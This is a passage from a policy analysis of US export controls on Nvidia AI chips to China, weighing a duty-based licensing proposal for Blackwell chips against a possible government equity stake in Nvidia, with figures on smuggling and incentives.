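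The quantity limit would also need to change. If US customers receive three quarters of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, they will get the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. A 50% cap applied to all of those chips would let China buy the equivalent of about 8.6 million, more than twice the 3.7 million it would have at the end of 2026 without any H200 sales. China might not buy that many, but the cap that limits H200 sales would barely restrain Blackwell sales.

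This proposal would have done more than any other to replace smuggled chips with legal ones. Even if Nvidia had passed the whole duty on to buyers, a B300 would have cost about $67,000, compared with roughly $375,000 on the black market in early December. Chinese companies would also have had less reason to rent Blackwells abroad. Few would have wanted the H200s that BIS approved, since a legal B300 would have done the same work for less money.

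The proposal would greatly increase China's computing power, unless Beijing limited imports as it did with the H200. Someone who thinks the main problem is lost sales and dependence on Huawei might accept that, but it would make little sense as a way to fight smuggling for anyone who wants to preserve the US lead. The defense bill would block the proposal until about mid-2028.

### A government stake in Nvidia

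Trump raised the idea of a US government stake in Nvidia in a *New York Post* interview on November 24, saying "I thought about it" and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). A week later, White House officials told Semafor that people should take his comments seriously. He had not yet discussed the idea with Nvidia, and nobody had said how large the stake would be or how the government would pay for it.

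The government already owns shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of Intel, using as leverage grants that Congress had approved for chipmakers. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to papers from a shareholder lawsuit that Primack describes. Nvidia depends on the government for export licenses, so it could face similar pressure.

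A stake would give the government different incentives from a duty. Suppose the government owns 9.9% of Nvidia, and Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 at a profit of $15,000. The table compares the government's share of that profit with what a 25% duty would raise.

| What happens to the chip | 25% duty | Government's share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells it to China under a license | $7,500 | about $1,500 |
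| Nvidia sells it to a US data center | $0 | about $1,500 |
| A Malaysian data center buys it and rents it to a Chinese company | $0 | about $1,500 |
| A Malaysian buyer smuggles it into China | $0 | about $1,500 |

With a duty, the government earns money only on licensed sales to China. It therefore has a reason to approve too many of them, but also a reason to stop smuggling and rental, which bring in no duty. If the government instead held a stake in Nvidia, it would earn as much from an American customer as from a Chinese one. A stake is better than a duty in that respect, because the government would gain nothing as an owner by licensing sales to China if Nvidia could sell all its chips outside China.

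The drawback is that the government, as a shareholder, would also profit when someone buys a chip to smuggle it, and could lose money by enforcing the controls. A 9.9% stake is worth $99 billion for every $1 trillion of Nvidia's value, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost the government $990 million per trillion. That is more than the duty could have raised on all of Nvidia's H200 sales through October, and Nvidia is worth several trillion dollars. Officials deciding whether to blacklist a large customer or restrict chip rentals would know that the announcement could cost the Treasury billions on paper.

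A government stake in Nvidia would probably not have changed the H200 approvals, which the administration already wanted, but it could have made the government slower to act against Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, or to issue the November rule. Supporters could answer that a large shareholder can push a company to improve compliance, and that a smuggling scandal also hurts the share price. But the government can already demand better compliance as a condition of Nvidia's licenses.

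*Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned against a stake. Primack expects any deal to draw scrutiny from Congress, where both parties are frustrated with Huang and the White House. The legal questions would depend on the terms. Buying shares at the market price is not a tax on exports, but demanding shares in return for licenses would raise the same problem under ECRA's fee ban as demanding cash.
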